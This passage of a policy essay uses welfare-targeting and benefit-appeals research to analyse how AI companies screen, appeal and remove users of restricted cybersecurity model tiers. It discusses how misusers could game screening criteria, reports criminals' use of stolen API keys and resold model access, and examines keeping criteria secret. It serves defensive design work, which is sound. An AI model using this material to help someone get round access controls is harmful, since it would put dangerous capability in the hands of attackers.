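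The release of the formula may not explain all of this, because the timing also fits another explanation. Over the same years, voters were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave politicians more reason to supply low scores.

In Georgia, households themselves seem to have manipulated their scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found a large cluster of scores at a threshold in a national welfare programme and studied how families had changed their scores.

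### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia keeps its formula secret, but anyone who answers the questionnaire can see which possessions it covers. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested whether the questions alone change people's behavior. They worked with the government to add two questions to the 2015 targeting census, which covered 25 million households. The first was about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, assigned at random across the country's 34 provinces. The second was about either SIM cards or toilets.

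About six months after the census, a separate national survey asked households what they owned. Households in provinces where the census had asked about televisions were 15 per cent less likely to report owning one, but shops there hadn't sold fewer televisions. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that underreporting accounted for at least 96 per cent of the difference. A year later, the difference in reported ownership had disappeared.

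The other three questions had no detectable effect. A SIM card is even easier to hide than a television, so ease of hiding does not seem to explain what people lie about, despite anecdotes about people hiding a television under a cloth when an enumerator arrives.

These households lied in a survey that had no bearing on their benefits. The experiment couldn't measure how many lied in the targeting census, because the census didn't ask about televisions in the other provinces, so there were no answers to compare. The rate of lying in the census could well have been higher.

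Households didn't change their actual behaviour, which is reassuring, but they faced a secret formula with dozens of traits. A family that doesn't know how much a television counts has little reason to go without one. If households had fully understood the rules, losing benefits for appearing richer would have worked like a tax of about 15 per cent on consumption.

### Bribes in India

In India, the officials who hand out Below Poverty Line cards, which mark a household as poor, sometimes take bribes. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) shows that when officials can be bribed, adding poverty indicators to an eligibility rule can make targeting worse, even if the longer rule predicts poverty better.

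Simple eligibility rules are easier to enforce because outsiders can check them. If a rule excludes anyone who owns a tractor, a neighbour or an inspector can see the tractor and ask why its owner has a welfare card. If the rule combines twenty traits, hardly anyone outside the office can tell whether a family qualifies, so an official can sell the card with less risk of being caught.

In *Targeting with Agents*, Niehaus and colleagues found that less eligible households paid larger bribes and were less likely to get cards, so the rules had some effect on who got one. But they also found that both tendencies were weak and that officials widely broke the rules.

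### Weighting traits by the cost of faking them

A standard proxy means test (PMT) gives the most weight to the traits that best predict consumption in a survey. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight propose also considering how easily people could change each trait once it affects their eligibility. This would shift weight from traits that predict well but are easy to fake to traits that predict moderately well but are hard to fake.

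Suppose an AI company scores applicants from 0 to 10 on two things: how professional their online profile looks and their record of credited vulnerability reports. An honest applicant scores 8 for the profile and 5 for the reports, while a misuser scores 2 for each. The profile score separates them better, so an analyst who ignores gaming gives it a weight of 0.8 and the reports 0.2.

In the model that Björkegren and colleagues use, each additional point is harder to fake than the last. An applicant who knows the rule will inflate a trait by

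V × w ÷ c

points, where w is the weight on the trait and c measures the cost of faking it. V, the value to the applicant of a higher score, is an addition for this example, since their model fixes it at 1. Let c be 0.1 for the profile and 1 for the reports, and assume for now that V is 1 and that the honest applicant doesn't game.

| | Profile 0.8, reports 0.2 | Profile 0.2, reports 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
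| Honest applicant | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Misuser who doesn't know the rule | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Misuser who knows the rule | 8.4 | 3.0 |

Under the first rule, the misuser raises the profile by 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8 points, and overtakes the honest applicant. The second rule separates the two applicants less well when neither games it, but it still ranks the honest applicant higher when the misuser does.

If everyone gamed a rule equally well, all the scores would rise together and the ranking wouldn't change, so it matters that honest applicants hold back. Gaming does the most damage when the people the rule should exclude are better at it, but it can make the rule more accurate when the people it should admit are better. Asking penetration testing firms for a recent client reference may improve accuracy, because an honest firm can get one with an email, while a gang would have to invent a client or find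 a dishonest one.

Many lenders and websites instead keep their rules secret and refit them as people adapt. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in a case they chose to show how standard methods can fail. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 before anyone gamed it and 3,961 afterwards. Refitting it once reduced the error to 626, but getting close to the 1.9 that the cost-weighted rule achieved from the start took roughly a thousand rounds. When nobody gamed, however, the cost-weighted rule had an error of 9.2, much worse than the ordinary regression's 0.27.

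They also ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. An app recorded how people used their phones, and each week it offered some of them money to change one habit, such as sending more texts. This showed how hard each habit was to fake. Participants could change outgoing messages more easily than incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their habits than those at the 10th.

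Later the app offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to people it classified as, for example, high earners. Revealing the details of the rule reduced the accuracy of standard methods by 23 per cent on average, but reduced that of the cost-weighted rules by only about 8 per cent. In some cases the rules were not very accurate to begin with, since phone habits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income.

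An AI company couldn't copy the whole method, because it has no sample of people whose intentions are known, but it could measure how hard each kind of evidence is to fake. It could do this by paying trusted testers to try to get fictitious applicants approved. The company could then stop relying on evidence that is easy to fake, though it still wouldn't know which evidence predicts misuse. Anthropic already seems to reason this way when it prefers a registry entry to a LinkedIn profile.

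### False purposes and earned credentials

The ways in which people got round welfare rules have counterparts in access screening, although nobody has measured how common they are there.

| Route | In welfare | In access screening |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | A household that hides its television | A false identity or an invented purpose |
| Real changes in behaviour | A household that goes without a television to stay eligible | A certificate or public record that someone earns in order to get in |
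| Corrupt or careless gatekeepers | An official who alters answers or sells a card | A reviewer, employer or administrator who lets in the wrong person |

Applicants can easily invent a purpose, so a description of planned work deserves little weight unless the company later compares it with what the user does, as Feldman and colleagues propose. Faking an identity is harder and riskier, because the applicant needs a convincing document and commits a crime by using it. That may deter casual misusers, but probably not organised criminals.

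Earning a real credential is the least studied way to game eligibility rules and may be the most important. Families in Indonesia didn't go without televisions to qualify for benefits they might never get, but a penetration testing certificate is useful even if the application for access fails. A criminal who studies for one learns skills that help them break into computers, and a credited vulnerability report can earn a bounty. Because these credentials are real, checking documents wouldn't catch the criminals who hold them.

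Some real changes that applicants make to qualify are welcome, however. If a firm buys hardware security keys only because Anthropic or OpenAI requires them, its accounts are still safer. An AI company can publish a requirement like this without worrying about gaming, provided it can verify compliance, because the security itself is what it wants. Requiring a certificate as a sign of honesty does invite gaming, because applicants can study for the exam without becoming more honest.

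### Gatekeepers who gain from saying yes

Municipal officials in Colombia gained votes by lowering families' scores, while the central government set the rules for the benefits. A similar conflict of interest could arise wherever an AI company relies on someone else to vouch for users. A university that sponsors a researcher benefits from her work but would bear only a small part of the harm if she helped start an epidemic. A penetration testing firm that runs background checks on its own staff also earns fees from the contracts they work on.

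Most institutions are probably honest, and one that vouches for someone who misuses access risks its reputation and its own access. But the Colombian case is a reason to check whether pressure makes them lenient. A provider could compare how often each institution's sponsored users break the rules, or look for suspiciously similar applications, much as Camacho and Conover looked for repeated answers.

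An AI company that screens users also has an interest in approving them, since approved users pay for what they use. Its reviewers could take bribes, although no public report describes a case. Carelessness is probably more common, and busy reviewers may approve a polished application without checking it.

The Indian study suggests a reason to prefer short, plain criteria, which is that they make favouritism easier to detect. An auditor can quickly check whether a firm held a CREST accreditation on the day a reviewer approved it. Checking whether a reviewer was right about an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is one of OpenAI's factors, is much harder. However, reviewers may judge honest applicants more accurately with a longer, more flexible assessment.

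### Resold, shared and stolen access

Someone who can't pass a screen can use the account of someone who has. Cash welfare has no close counterpart, because an agency loses little if a poor family gives its payment to a cousin. But using someone else's account can completely defeat an AI company's screening, because the company never checked the person making the requests.

Diversion can happen with or without the approved user's consent. The user might sell access or lend a login to a colleague, or a thief might steal a password or an API key. An insider might also divert access within an organisation by using an employer's account for private purposes that the approval didn't cover.

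Criminals already trade in ordinary access to AI models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, which they combined with cheap open models or with access from "illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Developers originally made this software for red teams, so the attackers had diverted the software as well as the model access.

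In October, the security company Bitsight reported that an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums ran on stolen AI keys (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*).

Neither report shows that criminals have bought or stolen access to a restricted tier. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin also notes that attackers could use open models without stealing an account. The reports do show that sellers and buyers exist. An account that can be used to write exploits should sell for more than one that can't, and stricter screening leaves fewer such accounts to buy. It could therefore increase the reward for diverting each approved account.

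### What security keys and seat limits can do

Security keys, short-lived API keys and approved internet addresses make stolen access harder to use. In one of Anthropic's misuse cases, attackers used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks. If the key had expired after seven days, they would have had to steal its replacement to keep their access.

Seat limits work by reducing the number of people who could leak access. If each approved user has an independent probability q of losing or passing on access in a year, the chance that an organisation with n users has at least one such case is

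1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q is one in 1,000. An organisation that fills the 75 seats Anthropic allows for Red Team Access then has a 7.2 per cent chance of at least one case in a year, and one that fills the 25 seats for Specialized Access has a 2.5 per cent chance. Across 200 organisations with 75 users each, Anthropic should expect about 15 cases a year. Better login security reduces q mainly by preventing theft. A user who wants to sell access can still hand over the results of the work, even if the login can't be shared.

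None of these measures tests intent. A misuser who passes the screen will be willing to buy a security key, because it also protects their own account from thieves. A gang that has set up a plausible firm needs only one of its 75 seats. Seat limits reduce the number of employees who might misuse their access, but they don't help the AI company identify them. For that, the company has to monitor what users do. Diversion makes this harder, because someone who buys access from an approved user may send requests that resemble that user's normal work.

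### Determined misusers and families near a cut-off

People who game welfare rules are often close to the eligibility cutoff. A Colombian family that gets its score lowered from 49 to 47 is barely richer than a neighbour who qualifies honestly, and the programme loses one family's subsidy. If a rule makes cheating somewhat harder, many such families will stop, because the benefit is modest and they have other uses for their time.

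A misuser may fall far short of the company's standard and still have much more to gain from a high score than an honest applicant. In the invented scoring example, the cost-weighted rule gave the honest applicant 5.6 and the misuser 3.0. If a higher score is worth four times as much to the misuser as the example assumed (V = 4), the misuser fakes four times as much. The profile rises to 10 and the reports to 5.2, which gives a weighted score of 6.2. The misuser overtakes the honest applicant once V is about 3.5. A gang planning a large extortion could easily value access that highly.

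Misusers can also choose the easiest route. If forged certificates become risky, they can recruit someone with a real one or buy a stolen key. Households applying for welfare have fewer alternatives and rarely have money to spend on cheating. An AI company can therefore take little reassurance from the Indonesian finding that people didn't change what they bought, because it describes the average behaviour of millions of ordinary households, while access screening has to deal with a few people who are unusually willing to pay, practise and try again.

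Making eligibility more expensive or time-consuming to fake still helps against misusers with little money or patience, who may be the majority, but it is unlikely to have the same effect on a state intelligence service.

### Publishing the criteria or keeping them secret

Governments usually publish the questions in a proxy means test but keep the formula secret. The evidence suggests that secrecy slows gaming. Scores in Colombia began to bunch only after officials had the formula, and disclosure reduced accuracy in Kenya. But no experiment has compared a published formula with a secret one in a running welfare programme. The people who cheated in Colombia were also officials, who would have needed some version of the rules to do their jobs.

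A secret rule also stays secret only until someone works it out or leaks it. A misuser can learn it by applying several times under different names, or from someone who has already been through the process. An honest applicant usually applies once under her own name and takes a refusal as final. A small firm may never apply because it doesn't know that a CVE credit would replace a whole file of evidence. So the people least able to discover a secret rule are often the ones it should let in. Explaining refusals on appeal poses the same problem, because it helps dishonest applicants as well as honest ones.

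Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from auditing the decisions. Camacho and Conover had the answers and the formula, whose disclosure had helped officials cheat, so they could show that some Colombian scores were impossible. If an AI company keeps its criteria secret, outsiders can't tell a cautious refusal from an arbitrary one, or notice that reviewers approve one kind of firm too readily.

A company could make its rule less predictable by adding randomness, but Björkegren and colleagues point out that this defeats a major purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how they are evaluated. A better compromise is to publish what evidence applicants must provide and keep secret the checks for fraud and the signals that trigger an investigation after approval. Honest applicants need to know whether a certificate counts, but not how the company spots a forged one. An independent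 auditor could examine the secret part under a confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic's current lists are fairly close to this, because they name the accepted evidence but a reviewer makes the final judgement. OpenAI names its factors without explaining how much each one matters, which gives a misuser less information to exploit but means a small firm has to guess what to send. A company gains little from secrecy about evidence that is hard to fake and easy to verify, such as an accreditation in a public registry. It should expect a criterion to stop working if that criterion works only while applicants don't know about it.

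## Appeals and the correction of wrong decisions

An AI company will refuse some honest applicants and admit some dishonest ones, however well it protects its criteria from gaming. Of these two groups, only the applicants who were wrongly refused have a reason to appeal, so appeals reduce only exclusion errors. To reduce inclusion errors, the company has to monitor users after approval and check them again later.

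Appeals also correct some wrongful refusals more easily than others. A second reviewer can notice a valid accreditation that the original reviewer overlooked. But if a tier requires a certificate that a self-taught researcher lacks, a second reviewer applying the same rule will refuse her again. Devereux and colleagues would call the first refusal an error in implementation and the second an error by design. An appeal can correct an error by design only if the reviewer may accept other evidence, or if the company changes the rule after enough similar appeals.

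### Appeals in US disability insurance

When the Social Security Administration refuses a claim for disability benefits, the applicant has 60 days to ask for a reconsideration, in which a different examiner reviews the file. The next stage is a hearing before an administrative law judge, who can question the applicant and consider new medical evidence. The applicant can then appeal to an appeals council and, after that, to the federal courts.

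According to the agency's statistics, examiners have approved a little under 40 per cent of first applications in recent years. Somewhat less than half of the people they refused asked for a reconsideration, and about 15 per cent of those succeeded. Judges approved roughly half of the cases that reached them. Hearings therefore reversed a much larger share of refusals than reconsideration, which was a second review of the same kind of file, though this may be partly because people who persist as far as a hearing have stronger cases.

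The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2017 that judges approved applicants with a lawyer or other representative at nearly three times the rate of those without one. GAO also estimated that the approval rate for a typical claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard it.

Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022), in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, found that having a representative from the start brought earlier awards to people who would otherwise have won only on appeal, and shortened the whole process by nearly a year. Much of the benefit of an appeal therefore comes from collecting evidence that the applicant could have provided at the start.

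Appeals are also slow. GAO found in 2020 that people who appealed in the 2015 fiscal year waited a median of 839 days for a final decision. Of about 9 million people who appealed between 2008 and 2019, 109,725 died before getting a final decision. After 839 days, an AI model would be several generations out of date, so a defender who won such a slow appeal would gain almost nothing.

Refused applicants can also start again. In *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, French and Song (2014) found that more than 60 per cent of the people whom a judge refused got benefits within the next ten years. They concluded that most applicants apply, appeal and reapply until they succeed. This is reassuring if the persistent applicants are disabled, but the same pattern in AI screening would be alarming if the persistent applicants were misusers.

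### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and those with good evidence are more likely to do so, though many others with good cases give up. The judges' approvals therefore don't show that about half of all refusals are wrong.

If a share a of refused applicants appeal and a share r of them win, then a × r of all refusals end in a reversal. Nobody has re-examined the remaining 1 − a. Even if every decision on appeal is correct, the share of refusals that were wrong can lie anywhere between

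a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

American health insurance shows how wide this range can be. Private insurers that run Medicare plans for older people require approval in advance for some treatments. According to KFF, a health research organisation, these insurers fully or partly refused 3.4 million requests in 2022. Patients or their doctors appealed 9.9 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 83.2 per cent of those. The insurers therefore reversed about 8 per cent of all refusals, but the true error rate could have been anything from 8 to 98 per cent.

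An audit gives a better estimate of the error rate. The US health department's inspector general reviewed a sample of 250 refusals that large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 13 per cent of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The audit and the appeals figures cover different years and insurers, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the 83 per cent success rate on appeal would have been far too high as an estimate of the error rate among all refusals.

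A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. By the time of a disability hearing, the applicant may have become sicker or supplied records that the examiner never saw. The rules also become easier to meet at 50 and again at 55, so some people qualify on appeal because they reached one of those ages after the first decision.

Appeals leave many errors uncorrected. In *How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?*, Benítez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust (2004) compared final decisions, after any appeals, with what applicants said about their health in a separate survey. They estimated that about 60 per cent of the people refused were disabled, and that about 20 per cent of those awarded benefits were not. The estimates assume that applicants' accounts of their own disability are right on average. Refused applicants may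 well exaggerate, so 60 per cent could be too high.

### Grievances under a proxy means test

Someone who disputes a PMT score has fewer grounds for appeal than someone who disputes a medical judgement. An official can visit again and correct the number of children or the cooking fuel. These checks are worth doing because enumerators make mistakes on the form, as they did in Indonesia. But if the original answers were right, the formula will give the same score however poor the family is.

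Pakistan's Benazir Income Support Programme partly solved this by adding grounds for appeal that weren't in the score. The programme paid households that scored 16.17 or less, but a household up to about five points above that could still get in on appeal if it had a disabled member, four or more young children, or an elderly member and very few other people. Families could also complain that the survey had missed them or recorded their identity details wrongly. This let officials reconsider near misses, where the formula was most likely to be wrong, without having to reconsider everyone.

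In the Philippines, officials who compile the national register of poor households post a provisional list in each village. Families left off the list can complain to a local committee, and so can neighbours who think a listed family is too well off. Usually only exclusion errors produce complaints, but here neighbours can also spot inclusion errors because they can see each other's houses. Outsiders have no similar way to notice that an AI company has approved a gang. Within an organisation, a colleague might notice misuse, which is one reason to give employees a way to report it directly to the AI company.

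### What refused applicants can do now

OpenAI used to offer rejected applicants no appeal. In the August 2026 version of its help page for Daybreak, it stated that verification "does not support retries or appeals". A member of staff had given the same answer in an undated exchange on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The applicant had passed the identity check, run by an outside company called Persona, but OpenAI still turned him down. He pointed out that the instructions on the page were to retry, and said he had done so four or five times. He also said a teammate had passed verification after several attempts on different devices.

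The rules had softened slightly by November. Applicants may now repeat the process if the verification page offers them another attempt. If they remain ineligible, OpenAI says that its support staff can't override the decision or give details about the checks behind it. This means nobody with the power to change the outcome will look at the case. Critics of the government's interventions in June complained that AI companies had no way to appeal, but the companies' own applicants have little more recourse.

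The refusal message that users quote makes this worse, because it says that either the person's identity couldn't be verified or the account is ineligible. A better passport photo might fix the first problem, but the second might be impossible to fix, so an honest applicant can't tell whether trying again could help.

People who lose access face similar obstacles. One user wrote in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that OpenAI had withdrawn his approval on 7 July because he was no longer on an eligible paid plan. OpenAI's email told him to contact support if he thought this was an error, but support replied that it couldn't override the result.

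Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. It recommends this mainly to people whose circumstances have changed or who have stronger evidence, and suggests they check that they applied from the right account and as the right type of applicant. Applicants can't edit or withdraw a submitted application, so someone who notices a dead link after applying may have to wait for a refusal and then reapply. Anthropic sometimes asks for more information before deciding, which could prevent a few of these refusals. It describes no separate appeal to a different reviewer and doesn't promise to explain a refusal.

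Reapplying works fairly well for applicants who left out evidence, because they can check the published lists to see what counts. It helps less when the evidence was complete but the reviewer misread it, since the applicant can only send the same documents again and hope for a different reviewer.

Anthropic has also offered a form for reporting suspected false positives. In its September approval email, Anthropic directed approved users to the form if its safeguards blocked work that their approval covered. Staff would then review that block. The form isn't a way to appeal a refused application.

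OpenAI has shown that it can reverse a decision to ban a user. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a security researcher known as @log4j who had used OpenAI's tools to study the software in his own Samsung television. On 23 October, OpenAI closed his account for "Cyber Abuse", and he lost access to about $500 of credit. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account, apologised, and told him the deactivation had been incorrect.

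This was an account ban, not a refused application, so different staff and rules may have applied. Before the reversal, programmers had argued about the case online, and an OpenAI researcher had publicly replied that the company had never banned reverse engineering. The publicity may not have caused the reversal, but most people who lose an account can't count on getting that kind of attention.

### The verification fault of August 2026

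On 19 August 2026, users began to report on OpenAI's forum that their approval for Daybreak Blue had disappeared. One had held it for eight days and another for more than a month, and several had received no warning. According to a reply posted in OpenAI's name in the same discussion, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, the cause was a technical issue that had affected "a limited set of users", who were to look for an email and verify their identity again.

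At about the same time, OpenAI apologized on its help page. It wrote that "this was our error" and that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. Five researchers also told TechCrunch they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI gave them the same explanation.

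The fault caused the loss of access that users complained about. The dates match, both the complaints and the fault concern individual Blue accounts, and OpenAI attributed the lost access to the fault. OpenAI had paused some of its model training in the same week over security concerns, which made the withdrawals look like a deliberate tightening of access, but nothing published connects them to the pause.

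OpenAI hasn't explained what went wrong. A fault may have erased valid approvals, or the verification process may have been approving people without checking them properly, and OpenAI withdrew those approvals once it noticed. The apology fits the second explanation better, since OpenAI wrote that it had both corrected the fault and removed access. OpenAI also made people reapply under its current requirements, when restoring valid approvals would have been easier. If the second explanation is right, OpenAI was trying to correct inclusion errors, and honest users lost access too.

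Some users who lost access because of a technical fault couldn't regain it. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had been approved for over a month reapplied as instructed, and OpenAI judged the account ineligible. Support confirmed that the fault had caused the original loss but said it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new decision. Others reported that the link in the email didn't work, or that the system locked them out after three failed attempts.

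Some of these users may never have met the requirements, and the verification page may have been broken for others. Neither the users nor outsiders can tell which explanation applies in a given case. OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts were affected or how many people regained access, and forum posts come mostly from people who didn't. In November the help page still included the apology and a warning that reapplying doesn't guarantee access.

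### What appeals would do in the invented pool

In the example of 100,000 applicants, the company refused 9,998 legitimate users and 16 of the 20 misusers. Suppose it introduces appeals that restore access to 30 per cent of the refused legitimate users and 25 per cent of the refused misusers.

| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users refused | 9,998 | 6,999 |
| Exclusion error rate | 10% | 7% |
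| Misusers admitted | 4 | 8 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |

The appeals let 2,999 legitimate users back in but double the number of misusers with access, which is about 750 legitimate users for each additional misuser. That is only slightly better than removing the screen entirely, since the original screen refused about 625 legitimate users for each misuser it stopped. With appeals in place, the company refuses 6,999 legitimate users and stops 12 misusers, or about 583 for each. Screening with appeals therefore makes sense only for a company that would refuse at least 583 legitimate users to stop one misuser, but no more than 750. A company with a higher limit should reject these appeals, and one with a lower limit should not use the screen at all.

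In general, the number of legitimate users restored for each additional misuser is

625 × r_L ÷ r_M

where r_L is the share of refused legitimate users whom the appeals restore and r_M is the share of refused misusers. Appeals are worth having if they distinguish the two groups better than the first decision did, so most of the benefit depends on keeping r_M low. The next table keeps r_L at 30 per cent.

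| Refused misusers restored | Additional misusers admitted, on average | Miss rate after appeals | Legitimate users restored for each additional misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.8 | 44% | 625 |
| 25% | 4 | 40% | 750 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 24% | 3,750 |

A careful reviewer may not be enough to keep r_M low, because these shares also depend on who appeals. Suppose that half of the refused legitimate users appeal and 60 per cent of those win, which gives the 30 per cent in the example. Suppose also that five in six refused misusers appeal, because they have more to gain, but only 30 per cent of those win, which gives 25 per cent. Misusers may instead appeal less often, because they would rather avoid attention or find it easier to buy a stolen account, but nobody has data on this.

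With those figures, the company would report that 60 per cent of appeals succeeded, although 99.8 per cent of the people it refused were harmless. The reversal rate would be much lower than the error rate, the opposite of the Medicare example, because the appeal reviewer can decide only whether applicants meet the company's criteria, and many harmless people don't meet them.

### How much each design reveals

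An appeals process can include several features, and a company doesn't have to adopt them all.

| Feature | Which problem it addresses | What a misuser learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Missing documents, mismatched names, applications from the wrong account | Little from a paperwork error, a lot from a fraud signal |
| New evidence | Incomplete applications, and records that have improved since | Which documents work, through repeated attempts |
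| Independent reviewer | Careless or biased decisions | Almost nothing |
| Provisional access to a lower tier | The cost of waiting | Nothing about the criteria, but some capability |
| Deadlines for the company | Backlogs | Nothing |
| Published reversal rates | Poor reviewing that outsiders can't otherwise see | Which tier is most lenient, if the figures are detailed |

The risk of telling applicants why they were rejected depends on the reason. If an AI company tells a firm that the names on its accreditation and registration don't match, an honest firm can correct this in minutes, and a forger learns only what any careful forger already knew. Telling a forger that several applications came from the same device would help them much more. The company could use a short list of standard reasons for problems with documents, eligibility and location, and a single vague reason whenever it suspects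 fraud. The vague reason would still be a hint, but a misuser who knows only that something looked suspicious can't easily tell what to change.

New evidence should probably count for more than a second review of the old evidence. Reconsideration in the US disability programme changes few decisions, and Hoynes and colleagues found that better-prepared claims succeed earlier. For AI access, the most useful new evidence would be independent of the first application, such as a call to a client listed in a public registry or proof that the applicant controls the systems they want to test. Another certificate of the same kind would add less. Under Pakistan's approach, which would also transfer fairly well, a testing firm with one certified tester instead of two could qualify through a listed alternative, but an applicant with no verifiable record could not.

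Independent review is the safest feature of an appeals process because the applicant doesn't need to learn how the decision was made. The reviewer could work for the AI company, as long as they did not refuse the original application and can see the fraud signals as well as the documents. However, GAO's figures on judges point to a risk. If two reviewers would often disagree, an appeal gives applicants, including misusers, another chance to be approved by luck. The company could measure how often reviewers differ by having two people decide a sample of cases separately.

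While an appeal is pending, Anthropic could give the applicant the same lower-tier access it already grants during a first review. This would reduce the harm from a slow decision, and the applicant's work in the lower tier would give the reviewer new evidence. Someone planning misuse can behave well for a month, so good conduct in Defense Access shouldn't be enough to get permission to develop exploits. In biology, there may be no safe lower tier for the request under appeal.

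Deadlines matter more here than in welfare because open models catch up within months. If an approval is worth most during a six-month head start, a three-month appeal uses up half of that time. But if appeals were automatically approved whenever the company missed the deadline, misusers would have a reason to flood the reviewers with appeals. It would be safer to refer late appeals automatically to a senior reviewer.

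A company that publishes its reversal rate should also publish the number of refusals and appeals, or readers will mistake the reversal rate for an error rate. An audit like the inspector general's would be more informative. The company, or preferably an outsider, would take a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed, and decide each case again with full evidence. This would show how often reviewers misapply the criteria, though not whether the criteria pick out misusers.

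### Finding users who shouldn't have been admitted

The US Social Security Administration checks for inclusion errors in its disability programme without waiting for complaints. By law, it must review at least half of the examiners' approvals for disability insurance before payments begin. It also reassesses recipients later, typically every three years if their condition might improve and every five to seven if it probably won't. People who lose benefits on medical grounds can appeal, and can ask to keep their payments during the appeal.

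An AI company could likewise have a second person review a share of new approvals, especially for the higher tiers, and recheck employers and certificates each year. Both companies reserve the right to remove users, and Anthropic can also narrow someone's access without withdrawing it. But a recheck that relies on the same documents will pass the same misusers. Their behaviour is better evidence, so most of the wrongly admitted users who are caught will be caught through monitoring.

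Removing users creates new exclusion errors. The screen in the example admitted 89,982 legitimate users and 4 misusers. If monitoring led to the removal of three misusers and, wrongly, 1 per cent of the legitimate users, about 900 legitimate users would lose access, or 300 for each misuser removed. The original screen refused more legitimate users for each misuser it kept out, but removal may do more harm than refusal because the person has built their work around the model.

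Whether users should keep their access during a dispute depends on why the company wants to remove it. If someone appears to be attacking a hospital, the company has to cut them off first and hear the appeal afterwards. If the company has found a fault in its own checks, as OpenAI did, it has no reason to suspect any one user. It could set a deadline for everyone affected to verify again, make sure the verification page works, and remove only those who fail. For a defensive tier such as Blue, a week or two of continued access would probably have carried little risk.

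## How to set the threshold for each tier

Appeals and monitoring correct some wrong decisions, but an AI company still has to decide how much evidence to ask for at the start. A stricter standard keeps out more misusers but also more legitimate users. The right threshold depends on how often each kind of error happens and how much damage it does.

### The trade-off in Indonesia and Peru

Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, simulated the full range of cut-offs for two cash programmes, one meant for roughly the poorest third of households in Indonesia and the other for the poorest 28 per cent in Peru. They fitted a proxy means test on half of the households in a national survey and tried it on the other half. For each cut-off they calculated the share of poor households that would get the money and the share of better-off households that would get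 it too. (They call the second figure the inclusion error, but its denominator is all better-off households, so it corresponds to a miss rate.)

An ROC curve plots the share of poor households paid against the share of better-off households paid, running from paying nobody to paying everyone. Raising the cut-off brings in more poor households and more better-off ones. To reach 80 per cent of the poor, the government would have to pay between 22 and 31 per cent of better-off households, and reaching the remaining poor would mean paying many more. Changing the cut-off only moves a programme along the curve, but a more accurate formula would improve the whole curve.

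The curve lists the options without showing which is best. To choose, Hanna and Olken held the budget fixed, so that each additional recipient made everyone's payment smaller, and calculated total welfare as

U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here yᵢ is a household's income per person, bᵢ is its payment per person, and ρ determines how much more a dollar matters to the poor. They set ρ at 3, which makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to a household with half the income. These cut-offs gave the highest welfare:

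| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population covered | 19% | 18% |
| Poor households left out | 58.2% | 52.4% |
| Better-off households included | 7.4% | 6.4% |

The best programme therefore leaves out more than half of the poor. It still does more good than a wider programme because it gives larger payments to the people it predicts are poorest, and Hanna and Olken found that it also did better than paying everyone. Exclusion error alone is a poor measure of how well a programme works.

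An AI company has no fixed budget to divide among its users, so it shouldn't copy these cut-offs. But it can copy the method of comparing the consequences of each cut-off instead of counting errors.

### When refusing does more good than harm

Let p be the chance that an applicant is a misuser, B the value lost by refusing a legitimate user, and H the expected harm (the average over possible outcomes) from admitting a misuser. B and H are both measured relative to the next best tool the person could get without the company's model.

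Refusing the applicant loses (1 − p) × B on average, while admitting them causes p × H of harm. The company should refuse when the second figure is larger, which happens when

p > B ÷ (B + H)

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H ÷ (B + H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Refusing an applicant corresponds to treating a patient, so B and H swap places.

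A threshold also shows how whoever set it weighs the two errors. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a company that refuses anyone with at least a one in 1,000 chance of being a misuser acts as if admitting a misuser were 999 times as bad as refusing a legitimate user.

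Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same thing in both the probability and the outcome. For access, if H already allows for the chance that monitoring will stop an attack, the company shouldn't also lower p for that reason.

### Break-even values in the invented pool

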